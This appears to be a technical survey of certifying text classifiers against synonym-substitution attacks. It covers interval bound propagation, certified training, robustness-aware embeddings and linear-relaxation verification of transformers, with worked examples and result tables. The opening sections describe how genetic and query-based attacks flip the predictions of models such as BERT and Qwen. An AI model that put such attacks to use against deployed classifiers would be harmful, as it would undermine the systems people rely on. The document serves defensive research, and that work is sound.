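# Randomized and deterministic certification against word substitution: certified accuracy and cost

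## Word substitution attacks and what a certificate promises

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, for instance film reviews into positive and negative, or news items into topics. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and swapping a few words for near-synonyms can change the class they assign, even though a human reader would see no important difference. A word substitution attack is a search for such swaps. A certificate is a guarantee that no combination of swaps from a stated list can change the class assigned to a particular text.

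### A review that flips

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, attacked a network that classified 90% of ordinary film reviews correctly. The network classified one review, which begins "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors", as negative with 78% confidence. The attack changed the opening to "horrific acting, horrific plot, and horrifying choice of actors", replaced "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters", and left the rest unchanged. The network then classified the review as positive with 59.8% confidence.

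The attack is a genetic algorithm. It keeps a pool of altered reviews, recombines the ones that come closest to flipping the answer, and uses only the network's output scores. It could change at most 20% of the words in a review, and it succeeded on 97% of 1,000 reviews that the network had originally classified correctly. To check whether the meaning had survived, Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. That agreement is high, but some of the altered reviews may have become ambiguous.

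Larger models have the same weakness. In *SAFER*, Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) ran a different attack on BERT, a widely used pre-trained language model, and its accuracy on film reviews fell from 91% to 20.1%. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) flipped a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B's predictions on 29.6% of the short review sentences they tried, with only 100 queries to the model per sentence.

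It is usually impractical to defend against word substitutions by checking every permitted combination, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of replaceable words. If each of ten words can be kept or replaced with one of four substitutes, there are 5^10 variants, or nearly ten million. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) reports a median of 10^31 variants and a maximum of 10^271 for IMDB film reviews. A computer that classified a million variants per second would need about 3 × 10^17 years for the median review.

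### What the attacker may do

A guarantee against every combination of word substitutions must define which combinations are allowed. Each word has a substitution set, which contains the word itself and the words an attacker may replace it with. In an all-words attack, the attacker may replace every word at once, each with a member of its own substitution set, so the number of variants of the text is the product of the sizes of all the sets. In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker may replace at most a stated number of words, which Ye and colleagues call R. When R equals the length of the text, the attack is an all-words attack.

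When an attacker can replace only a few words, the variants of a sentence can be few enough for a computer to check them all. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) studied single sentences from film reviews. The test sentence with the most variants had 49 with one synonym substitution allowed, 674 with two, and 5,136 with three. They checked every variant at these budgets, but found exhaustive checking unworkable once six or more substitutions were allowed.

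Budgets also differ in which replacement words they allow. Huang and colleagues allow only synonyms, while *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) limits the number of changed words but allows any replacements. A guarantee against three arbitrary replacements therefore does not imply a guarantee against near-synonyms in every position, or vice versa. Neither guarantee covers inserted or deleted words, for which *CERT-ED* (2024) offers a separate kind of certificate.

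### How Jia and colleagues build substitution sets

The all-words attack of Jia and colleagues has become a common reference point. It chooses substitutes for a word using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms because "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts. Jia and colleagues therefore use "counter-fitted" vectors, which other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The candidates for a word are its eight nearest neighbours among these vectors, minus any beyond a distance threshold, so many words have fewer than eight candidates or none.

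A filter then removes candidates that do not fit the sentence. A language model assigns a probability to the original word with the six words on either side of it, and to the same stretch with the candidate substituted. The candidate stays only if the log probability drops by no more than 5. Jia and colleagues apply this filter only at test time. They train the network to withstand all the unfiltered candidates so that it does not specialise in the quirks of one language model.

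Alzantot and colleagues had used the same components, but their attack replaced one word at a time and recomputed the neighbours and scores from the altered text. One replacement could permit or forbid another, and a word could drift from its original meaning over several steps. Jia and colleagues fix every substitution set in advance from the original text and do not allow a word to be replaced more than once. Without these restrictions, there would be no well-defined collection of variants to certify.

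Treating all synonyms as one word would make the network immune by construction, but it would also merge words that a sentiment classifier needs to tell apart. Synonyms have synonyms of their own, and when Jia and colleagues merged every chain of them into one class, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary fell into a single class that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

The sets are also imperfect lists of synonyms. In one review whose classification Jia and colleagues' attack flipped, a film "shot on a small budget" became one "murdered on a tiny budget". A certificate covers the listed words, whether or not they keep the meaning, and does not cover good synonyms missing from the list. Researchers also build their lists differently. Ye and colleagues accept words above a similarity threshold in their own adjusted vector space, while Huang and colleagues take pairs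 from a paraphrase database and keep those with matching parts of speech. Two certified accuracies on the same dataset can therefore refer to attackers of quite different strength. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, still use the settings that Jia and colleagues inherited, taking eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5.

### Robust, certified and attack accuracy

Ideally, researchers would measure a classifier's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed substitution. Computing this exactly is infeasible for long texts because it would require enumerating all the substitutions, but researchers can compute lower and upper bounds on it.

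Attack accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a particular search for harmful substitutions. A search may miss a harmful combination that exists, but it cannot produce one that does not, so attack accuracy is never lower than robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that also carry a certificate. Each of these inputs is robust, but other robust inputs may lack a certificate. Hence, on the same inputs and with the same substitution sets:

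certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be small or very large. Jia and colleagues trained one network on IMDB to be easy to certify. Its certified accuracy was 74.2% and its accuracy under the genetic attack was 75.0%, so its robust accuracy is known to within a point. They trained another network of the same type with data augmentation, adding copies of the reviews with random word substitutions to the training data. Its certified accuracy was 0.3% and its accuracy under the same attack was 35.2%, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two.

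A missing certificate shows only that the proof failed, so the 0.3% does not mean that an attacker can fool the augmented network on everything else. Certification methods cover a larger and simpler set of possibilities than the real variants, and the proof can fail because of a possibility that no actual choice of words produces. Huang and colleagues showed this directly, using sentences short enough to check exhaustively. A network with ordinary training was robust to any three synonym swaps on 69.8% of test sentences, but the interval bounds failed to verify most sentences for networks trained this way, so many of the sentences without a certificate were safe.

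The opposite mistake is to treat a model that survives an attack as robust. Huang and colleagues also tested misspellings, with up to three altered characters per sentence. A network they trained on one attack's output was 74.9% accurate against that attack, but its robust accuracy under the exhaustive check was 25.8%. For synonyms the two figures were much closer, at 76.8% and 74.6%, though the exhaustive check still found changed predictions that the attack had missed. For example, replacing "provides" with "gives" in a sentence about what Hollywood "too rarely provides" changed the prediction.

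Papers sometimes label accuracy under attack as certified accuracy. Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics, but this figure is their network's accuracy under one attack, which is not a guarantee. They also computed it only on texts that the network had classified correctly before the attack. Since the network classified 63.3% of unaltered texts correctly, the share of all test inputs that survived the attack must be closer to 57%.

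### Two kinds of guarantee

The methods that issue certificates fall into two families, which certify different classifiers. A deterministic verifier proves bounds on the output of the network itself. Interval bound propagation (IBP), for example, computes a lower and an upper bound for every intermediate value in the network, layer by layer. If the final bounds leave the correct class ahead for every allowed variant of the text, the certificate holds with certainty. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It takes the network as a base classifier and builds a smoothed classifier around it, which returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to give on a randomly altered copy of the text. The certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer will not change, but it guarantees nothing about the base classifier used alone. Because the method estimates the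 probabilities from a sample of altered copies, the certificate also has a stated chance of error, such as 1%.

### Datasets and models

Four datasets recur in this literature.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Decide whether a full film review is positive or negative | 2 | 215 to 229 words |
| SST-2 | Decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 2 | about 20 words |
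| AG News | Assign a news text to World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech | 4 | 43 words |
| SNLI | Decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis) | 3 | 9 words (hypothesis) |

The higher IMDB figure and the SNLI figure come from Alzantot and colleagues. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) gives the lower IMDB figure, the AG News figure, and the figure of 20 words for Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film-review texts used here in place of SST-2. Alzantot and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both let the attacker change the hypothesis in SNLI but not the premise.

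Length matters because every additional word multiplies the number of variants. In a review of 229 words, an average of fewer than 1.4 choices per word is enough to reach 10^31 variants. At the same rate, a nine-word hypothesis would have fewer than twenty, which a computer could try one by one. A long text also gives an attacker more words to try replacing. Jia and colleagues tested simple networks that pool a text's word vectors without regard to order. After ordinary training, their accuracy under attack was 9.6% on IMDB and 40.5% on SNLI. The tasks differ in other ways too, so length need not explain the whole gap, but Alzantot and colleagues also blamed short sentences for their attack's lower success on SNLI, 70% against 97% on IMDB. A fixed budget of replacements changes the comparison because it covers a larger share of a short text. Three words are about 1% of a typical IMDB review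 and a third of a typical SNLI hypothesis.

The classifiers are mostly of three types. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters to every run of a few neighbouring words and then pools the results. A recurrent network, usually an LSTM, processes the words in order and updates an internal state at each one. A transformer, such as BERT or one of today's large language models, uses an operation called attention to recompute each word's representation from those of the other words, over many layers. The type matters greatly for a deterministic verifier, which needs a rule for bounding each operation in the network and tends to lose precision as the layers add up. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's outputs, but it needs a great many of them, and each requires a forward pass, which is one evaluation of the model on one input.

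## Interval bound propagation for word substitutions

Interval bound propagation (IBP) tracks a range for every activation, or intermediate value, in the network, so a single pass covers all the variants of a text. Gowal, Dvijotham et al. (2018) made IBP practical for training image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Jia et al. and Huang et al. applied it to text in 2019.

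### From a substitution set to a box

A network represents each word as a vector, and an attacker who replaces the word swaps that vector for another from a short list. Interval arithmetic needs a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate instead of a list. Jia and colleagues therefore take the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the vectors of all the words in the substitution set. If φ(w)_j is coordinate j of the vector for word w, the limits for a word with substitution set S are

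l_j = min φ(w)_j and u_j = max φ(w)_j, over all w in S.

Each word in the text has its own box, which has zero width if the word has no substitutes. The boxes vary independently in IBP, which adds no error because an attacker can also vary the words independently in an all-words attack. The over-approximation comes from within each box, which contains many points that are not the vector of any word. These points are included because IBP accepts only intervals as input, as *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) points out. A certificate for the whole box is still valid for the words in it.

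### How each operation changes the box

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant vector b. Fully connected and convolutional layers both have this form. An output is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Gowal and colleagues compute this by describing each interval by its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2:

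new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

Here |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The new lower and upper bounds are the centre minus the radius and the centre plus the radius.

Most activation functions are monotone, meaning their output never falls when their input rises. Examples are the sigmoid, tanh and ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For monotone functions, IBP applies the function to the lower and upper limits.

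The affine and monotone rules are enough for a simple convolutional network. LSTMs and attention also multiply activations by one another, and attention uses the softmax function, so Jia and colleagues derived rules for both operations. A product takes its extreme values when each factor is at one of its limits, so IBP computes the four products l₁l₂, l₁u₂, u₁l₂ and u₁u₂ and keeps the smallest and the largest. If one factor lies between −1 and 2 and the other between 3 and 4, the product lies between −4 and 8. Attention scores are sums of such products, so IBP adds the products' lower limits to get the lower limit of a score and their upper limits to get the upper limit.

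Softmax turns a list of scores z into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of item c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all items j. It is largest when the item's own score is at its upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits:

upper limit = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(l_j)), summing over all j other than c.

Exchanging the upper and lower limits gives the lower limit of the weight.

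The network outputs one score for each class, and the text is certified if the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score. With only two classes, a network can instead output a single score whose sign decides the class, as Jia and colleagues' IMDB networks do. The text is then certified if the score's whole interval lies on the correct side of zero.

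### A worked example

Suppose a text is the single word "good", its correct class is positive, and an attacker may replace the word with "great" or "fine". The invented word vectors, with coordinates x and y, are (2, 1) for "good", (3, 2) for "great" and (1, 1) for "fine". The smallest box around them runs from 1 to 3 in x and from 1 to 2 in y, so its centre is (2, 1.5) and its radius is (1, 0.5).

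The affine layer has two outputs, x − y and x + y − 3. Their centres are 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. All the weights are 1 or −1, so both radii are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and both outputs lie between −1 and 2. The ReLU raises the lower limits to 0 and gives two results, a₁ and a₂. The last layer computes a positive score, a₁ + a₂ + 1.5, and a negative score, a₁.

| | Vector | After affine layer | After ReLU | Positive score | Negative score |
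|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2.5 | 1 |
| great | (3, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 4.5 | 1 |
| fine | (1, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
| IBP limits | 1 to 3, 1 to 2 | −1 to 2, −1 to 2 | 0 to 2, 0 to 2 | 1.5 to 5.5 | 0 to 2 |

The network classifies all three words correctly, with a margin of at least 1.5. IBP still fails to certify the text because its lower bound on the positive score (1.5) is below its upper bound on the negative score (2).

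Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this problem by merging the last affine layer with the test. They bound the difference between the two scores rather than each score separately. In the example, a₁ cancels and the difference is a₂ + 1.5, which is never below 1.5, so the text is certified. In their image experiments, merging the layer with the test gave a small but consistent improvement.

### Where the bounds become loose

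Part of the error in the example comes from the starting box. Its corner (3, 1), where no word lies, combines the x coordinate of "great" with the y coordinate of "good". The first affine output is 2 at that corner but at most 1 for the actual words.

The rest of the error comes from treating a layer's outputs as independent. After the affine layer, the intervals allow both outputs to equal 2 at once. However, the first output reaches 2 only at the corner (3, 1), where the second is 1, so no point in the starting box produces (2, 2). The same thing happened in the failed test, where the lower limit of the positive score used a₁ = 0 and the upper limit of the negative score used a₁ = 2.

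*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) expresses this loss exactly for networks made only of linear layers. With two layers W₁ and W₂ and a starting radius r, the tightest possible box around the output has radius |W₂W₁| r, but IBP computes |W₂||W₁| r. IBP's radius can be larger because it takes the absolute values of the matrix entries before multiplying, which prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling. If a further layer added the two affine outputs in the example, the sum would be 2x − 3, with a true radius of 2, but IBP would add the two radii of 1.5 and obtain 3.

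IBP also loses dependencies between values at nonlinear operations. When a ReLU's input may be negative or positive, IBP keeps a range for the output but no connection between output and input. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) contrasts this with the convex hull, a tighter shape that preserves some of the connection. In a softmax over two scores that both lie between 0 and 1, IBP allows each weight to be as high as 0.73. The intervals therefore permit weights that add up to 1.46, although real softmax weights always add up to 1.

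These errors compound with each layer. Mao and colleagues proved that, in linear networks with random initial weights, the ratio of the tightest radius to the IBP radius shrinks exponentially with depth. Even a small network can lose a certificate this way. In one of their examples, a network with one hidden layer always scores the wrong class at least 0.3 below the correct one, but the IBP bound allows the wrong class to score 0.6 above.

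### Certified training

A network that has learned only to classify gives IBP little to work with, because nothing in ordinary training keeps the intervals narrow. Certified training adds the width of the intervals to what the network must improve. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Certified training also computes the loss for the worst scores that the bounds permit, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. It then minimises a weighted combination:

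loss = (1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss

For "good" in the example above, the ordinary cross-entropy loss is 0.20. The worst-case scores are 1.5 for positive and 2 for negative, which give a loss of 0.97. Jia and colleagues set κ to 0.8 on IMDB, so the combined loss would be 0.82, nearly all of it from the worst-case loss. Training can reduce it by finding weights that still separate the classes but produce narrower intervals. Since the bounds are ordinary functions of the weights, the standard training algorithm works without change.

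Minimising the worst-case loss from the start can fail because the first intervals are so wide that the network learns little from them. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with a box of zero size and widen it gradually, which they found necessary for images. Jia and colleagues do the same for words. They set each limit of the box a fraction ε of the way from the original word's coordinate to the edge of the full box, and raise ε from 0 to 1 during training. At ε = 0.5, the box around "good" in the example would run from 1.5 to 2.5 in x and from 1 to 1.5 in y. Jia and colleagues also raise κ gradually from 0.

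Jia and colleagues tested how much the schedule matters by disabling each part in turn and measuring certified accuracy on 1,000 IMDB reviews from their development set. The bag-of-words network ignores word order.

| Schedule | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box and κ both grow | 68.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Full box from the start, κ grows | 46.6% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
| Box grows, κ fixed | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
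| Full box from the start, κ fixed | 66.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

Widening the box gradually helped every network, by 1 to 22 points. The gain was small for the LSTM and the bag-of-words network when κ was fixed. Raising κ gradually did not help when the box also widened gradually.

After certified training, IBP's bounds can be very close to exact. Gowal and colleagues compared the error rates that IBP could guarantee for their image classifiers with those from a much slower solver designed to give exact answers. For handwritten digits under one size of pixel change, IBP guaranteed an error rate of at most 8.21%, and the solver lowered this only to 8.05%. The gap was larger in some other settings. For small changes to colour photographs, the solver lowered the guaranteed rate from 55.88% to 49.98%. These networks had adapted to IBP during training, so the results are weak evidence of how tight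 its bounds are for other networks.

Training with a more precise method than IBP has usually produced worse networks, and Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to harder optimisation problems. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that the best certified training methods for images still rely on IBP. The newer ones combine it with training on the results of attacks.

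### Jia and colleagues' results on IMDB

Jia and colleagues tested three kinds of network, including the CNN with 74.2% certified accuracy, on 1,000 randomly chosen IMDB test reviews. They used a sample because the genetic attack is slow on long texts. Each cell of the table gives certified accuracy first and accuracy under the genetic attack second.

| Network | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
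|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.8% / 9.6% | 3.5% / 34.6% | 68.9% / 70.5% |
| CNN | 0.1% / 7.9% | 0.3% / 35.2% | 74.2% / 75.0% |
| LSTM | 0.0% / 6.9% | 0.0% / 33.0% | 63.0% / 64.7% |

The CNN's certified accuracy was 0.1% after ordinary training and 74.2% after certified training. Looser bounds for the ordinary network cannot explain the whole gap, because the attack also fooled that network on most reviews. Certified training made the network more robust and made that robustness provable. With 1,000 reviews, the sampling error on the 74.2% is a little under three percentage points in either direction.

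The LSTM did worst of the three models. It processes a long review in hundreds of sequential steps, and Jia and colleagues suggest that the bounds loosen along the way. But the trained LSTM's certified accuracy is within two points of its accuracy under attack, so loose bounds at test time explain little of the shortfall. Loose bounds may instead lower accuracy by pushing the network during training towards functions that are easy to bound but classify less well.

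Sequence length alone does not make the method fail. Jia and colleagues also built an artificial task in which an LSTM had to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any other word. The LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. However, the sequences had at most ten words, and training got stuck unless it began with many rounds using only the ordinary loss.

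After certified training on IMDB, the reviews that the genetic attack could still flip were mostly ones the CNN had classified correctly with low confidence. Its original confidence was above 70% on only 14% of these reviews, compared with 92% for the ordinary network. Replacing many words also no longer helped the attack, which either flipped the certified network's answer by changing a couple of words or failed.

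Jia and colleagues draw substitutes from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and a word outside it cannot be replaced. A network could be certified by basing its answers on such words, so the researchers deleted them from every review. This only partly solves the problem, since 24,389 of the words in the vocabulary have no substitutes either.

#### The loss of clean accuracy

Certified training also lowered the CNN's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test reviews that it classified correctly, from 89% to 81%. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so this drop accounts for about half of the gap between 89% and 74.2%.

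The network was not overfitting, because it classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, less than the ordinary network achieved on unseen reviews. Making the network deeper or wider did not fix the low training accuracy.

Mao and colleagues offer an explanation. In a network of two linear layers, IBP is exact only if all the routes from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels. They show that if the two layers combine into a 100 × 100 matrix and no weight is zero, the designer can choose at most 199 of the matrix's 10,000 signs freely. Training with IBP pushes networks towards this same-sign condition, which makes them easier to bound but limits what they can represent. The theorem covers linear networks and the supporting experiments used images, so applying the explanation to text is an extrapolation.

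Later work also reports a drop in clean accuracy. Bouri and colleagues retrained IBP baselines on IMDB in 2026, and clean accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.7% for a CNN and from 89.1% to 77.6% for a bidirectional LSTM. Tuning may explain some of the drop. Kaulen and colleagues searched systematically over training settings for image classifiers and often found networks with higher clean and certified accuracy than the published ones. They argue that researchers should report the whole range of trade-offs, since a single result reflects one choice of loss weights. In Jia and colleagues' training loss, the weight is κ, which they varied between 0.01 and 1 to trade clean accuracy for accuracy under attack.

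In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) consider IBP overly conservative and bound the network's derivatives instead. If an output changes by at most M_j per unit of change in input coordinate j, then moving each coordinate by δ_j changes the output by at most the sum of M_j|δ_j|. Training penalises large values of M_j. In Bouri and colleagues' comparison, networks trained this way kept a clean accuracy of about 90% on IMDB. Bouri and Saoud also report a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3%, but this figure matches accuracy under a single attack, as the Yahoo! Answers figure does. It therefore does not show that bounding derivatives can certify more reviews than IBP.

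### Covering a fixed number of replacements

The box suits an attack that may replace every word, but it is larger than necessary when the attacker may replace only a few. A box around all the variants with up to three changed words also contains the variants in which every word has changed, because intervals cannot limit the number of changes. Huang and colleagues replace the starting box with what they call a simplex, a shape that reflects the limit on changed words.

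Huang and colleagues begin with a budget of one word. If there are M ways to replace a single word, the original text and its M variants give M + 1 points, each the sequence of word vectors for one text. The simplex is the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex shape that contains them. For a budget of δ words, they keep the original text x as one corner and move every other corner δ times as far from x, so a corner at p moves to x + δ(p − x).

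The larger simplex contains every text with up to δ replacements. For example, when δ = 3, a text with two changed words is represented by x plus the two shifts those changes cause. This point is the average of x and the two corresponding corners, because each corner triples one of the shifts and averaging three points divides it by three. The number of corners stays at M + 1 whatever the budget. However, the simplex also contains points that correspond to no text, such as the outer corners, each of which moves a single word three times as far as the actual replacement would.

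IBP propagates intervals, so the simplex can be used only for the first layer. An affine function on a convex hull takes its extreme values at the corners. Huang and colleagues therefore pass each corner through the first affine layer and its activation function, record the smallest and largest value of each output, and use ordinary intervals for the remaining layers. In the worked example above, with a budget of one word, the corners are the three real words. The first activation then lies in [0, 1] instead of [0, 2], the upper limit of the negative score falls to 1, and the original test succeeds without merging any layers.

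Huang and colleagues also used certified training, raising the weight on the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.75. They trained for three replacements and tested for up to six, on single sentences from film reviews and on news texts with misspellings. Their networks had only a few layers, and they expected the bounds to be looser in deeper networks.

### Shrinking the starting box

Since every later interval depends on the first ones, several researchers have tried to make the starting box smaller by changing the word vectors. The size of the box depends on the orientation of the vectors as well as the distances between them. Three substitutes at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) lie on a diagonal line, and the smallest axis-aligned box around them is a square with sides of length 2. If the line lay along an axis, the box would have no width in the other direction.

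Jia and colleagues pass the pre-trained word vectors through an extra layer and draw the boxes around its outputs. The network learns this layer during certified training, so it can rotate and compress groups of substitutes to fit well into boxes. Without the layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, their CNNs reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set. Measured relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary, the layer narrowed the boxes of 78.2% of the words that have substitutes under certified training, compared with 54.5% under ordinary training, which is little more than chance.

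Before training, Huang and colleagues instead switched to counter-fitted word vectors, which put synonyms close together. They suspected that substitutes were often far apart in ordinary vector spaces. The number of sentences that IBP could verify rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest gain in a network given only ordinary training. Clean accuracy fell slightly.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, train the vectors specifically to shrink the boxes. Their method is called EIBC, for embedding interval bound constraint. For a word w, it finds the largest distance to any synonym in each coordinate and adds these distances up. For "good" in the worked example, the largest distance is 1 in both coordinates, so the total, D(w), is 2. The loss for the word is

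D(w) − average of min(d(w, v), α) + α,

where the average runs over randomly chosen words v that are not meant to be synonyms, and d(w, v) is the sum of the distances between w and v in all coordinates. Reducing the loss pulls synonyms together and pushes other words away until they are α apart, after which the push stops.

Without the push, chains of synonyms linking "good" to "bad" would collapse into one place, and the network could no longer tell the words apart. Wang and colleagues found that a small α gave low clean accuracy, but nearly all the correct answers could be certified. A larger α raised clean accuracy, until the boxes grew so large that certified accuracy began to fall. They set α to 10.

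Wang and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that, for a fixed network, the width of the output intervals is at most a constant times the width of the starting box. A smaller box lowers this limit, but the constant depends on the network's weights, and further training can increase it. This happened in their experiments, where a network with EIBC vectors reached substantial certified accuracy after one pass of ordinary training over the data, but more ordinary training reduced it. Combining EIBC with certified training gave the best results. On IMDB, this raised certified accuracy from 76.7% to 84.8% in their own implementation, with half as many passes over the data.

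EIBC also benefits from measuring the box in every coordinate. When Wang and colleagues penalised only the widest coordinate, certified accuracy on IMDB fell by 24 points, because the other coordinates could stay wide without increasing the penalty.

The vectors also helped against substitutes that were missing during training. Wang and colleagues trained networks with only part of each word's synonym list and then certified them against the full list. As that part shrank, certified accuracy fell quickly for IBP alone but stayed fairly stable for EIBC with ordinary training. All these results come from convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues state that the combination with IBP does not carry over to BERT, because the bounds become too loose in its attention layers.

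## Deterministic verification of transformers

Several research groups have built verifiers for transformers that keep more information about each activation than the lower and upper limits used in IBP. The resulting bounds are much tighter but take more computation, and the models these groups have verified are small.

### Why intervals are loose in attention

An attention layer computes three vectors for each word: a query, a key and a value. To update a word, the layer takes the dot product of that word's query with the key of every word in the text, which gives one score per word. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the updated representation is the weighted average of the values. A transformer layer runs several such attention heads in parallel and passes the result through a small feed-forward network.

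If an attacker can replace words, the queries, keys and values all become uncertain. Attention then multiplies uncertain quantities by each other twice, first queries by keys and then attention weights by values. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* that feed-forward networks avoid this because they multiply activations only by fixed weights. Attention also makes the output at each position depend on the inputs at all positions, so the number of connections grows with the square of the text's length.

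IBP can give bounds that are much too wide for softmax attention. Suppose a head takes a softmax-weighted average of the numbers 5 and 4, and both scores lie between 0 and 1. The true output ranges from 4.27 to 4.73. IBP bounds each weight separately between 0.27 and 0.73, so its output range is 2.42 to 6.58, even though any weighted average of 5 and 4 must lie between 4 and 5.

This loss is avoidable. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, proved that the average is lowest when the words with the smallest values have scores at their upper limits and the rest have scores at their lower limits. After sorting the words by value, a verifier needs to check only K + 1 combinations for K words. In a small attention model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, this calculation raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8% at one perturbation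 size. The bound is the tightest possible from score intervals alone, so improving it requires information that the intervals discard, such as the fact that a replacement that raises a word's score may also lower its value.

Layer normalisation is another source of error. It divides each word's representation by the standard deviation of its coordinates, which depends on all of them. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, considers a representation that can move a fixed total distance in any direction. A method that treats the coordinates separately allows every coordinate to change by almost the whole distance at the same time. For a representation with d coordinates, it overestimates the quadratic part of the change in variance by a factor of d − 1. In GPT-2 small, whose representations have 768 coordinates, the factor is 767. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem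 by removing the division by the standard deviation from the models they verified, and report that accuracy stayed comparable.

The errors also compound with depth. Shi and colleagues measured how far one word's vector could move before IBP failed to certify the prediction. Each added layer reduced this distance by a factor of roughly 300 to 1,400. They did not use certified training, which would probably have slowed the decline.

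### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each activation below and above with linear functions of the input instead of constants. When later operations combine these functions, terms from the same input can cancel.

Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, and a network computes a query q = 2 + x and a key k = 2 − x from it. Their product is 4 − x², which lies between 3 and 4. IBP bounds q and k separately, each between 1 and 3, so it puts the product between 1 and 9, although a product of 9 would require x to be both 1 and −1.

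Shi and colleagues bound a product with two planes. If q lies between l_q and u_q, and k between l_k and u_k, then

qk ≥ l_k q + l_q k − l_q l_k

qk ≤ u_k q + l_q k − l_q u_k

The first inequality holds because (q − l_q)(k − l_k) cannot be negative, and the second because (q − l_q)(u_k − k) cannot be negative. In the example, they become qk ≥ q + k − 1 and qk ≤ 3q + k − 3. They improve on the interval bounds only once the verifier substitutes the formulas for q and k. The lower bound is then (2 + x) + (2 − x) − 1, which equals 3 because x cancels. The upper bound becomes 5 + 2x, which is at most 7. The range therefore narrows from [1, 9] to [3, 7].

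For softmax, the verifier bounds each exponential between two straight lines, adds these bounds to bound the denominator, bounds the denominator's reciprocal, and treats the division as another product.

A verifier can work backward or forward through the network. A backward calculation starts from the final score and rewrites it in terms of earlier and earlier layers, which gives tighter bounds but requires coefficients for every pair of positions in attention. A forward calculation expresses each activation directly in terms of the words that may change. Shi and colleagues work forward through attention and backward through everything else. On models with a quarter of the usual width, this took 24 to 26 seconds, while a fully backward calculation took 140 to 181 seconds and gave almost identical bounds. A fully forward calculation took only 12 to 15 seconds, but its certified distances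 were noticeably shorter.

For their main experiments, Shi and colleagues trained transformers with up to three layers of width 256 from scratch on Yelp reviews and on SST, the collection of film-review sentences from which SST-2 is drawn. The attacker may move the vector of a single word anywhere within a ball of a given radius. The table shows the largest radius, in straight-line distance, that each method could certify, averaged over ten correctly classified sentences. The last column gives the average distance to the nearest real word that changes the prediction.

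| Dataset | Layers | IBP | Linear relaxation | Nearest word that changes the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 0.00000000067 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

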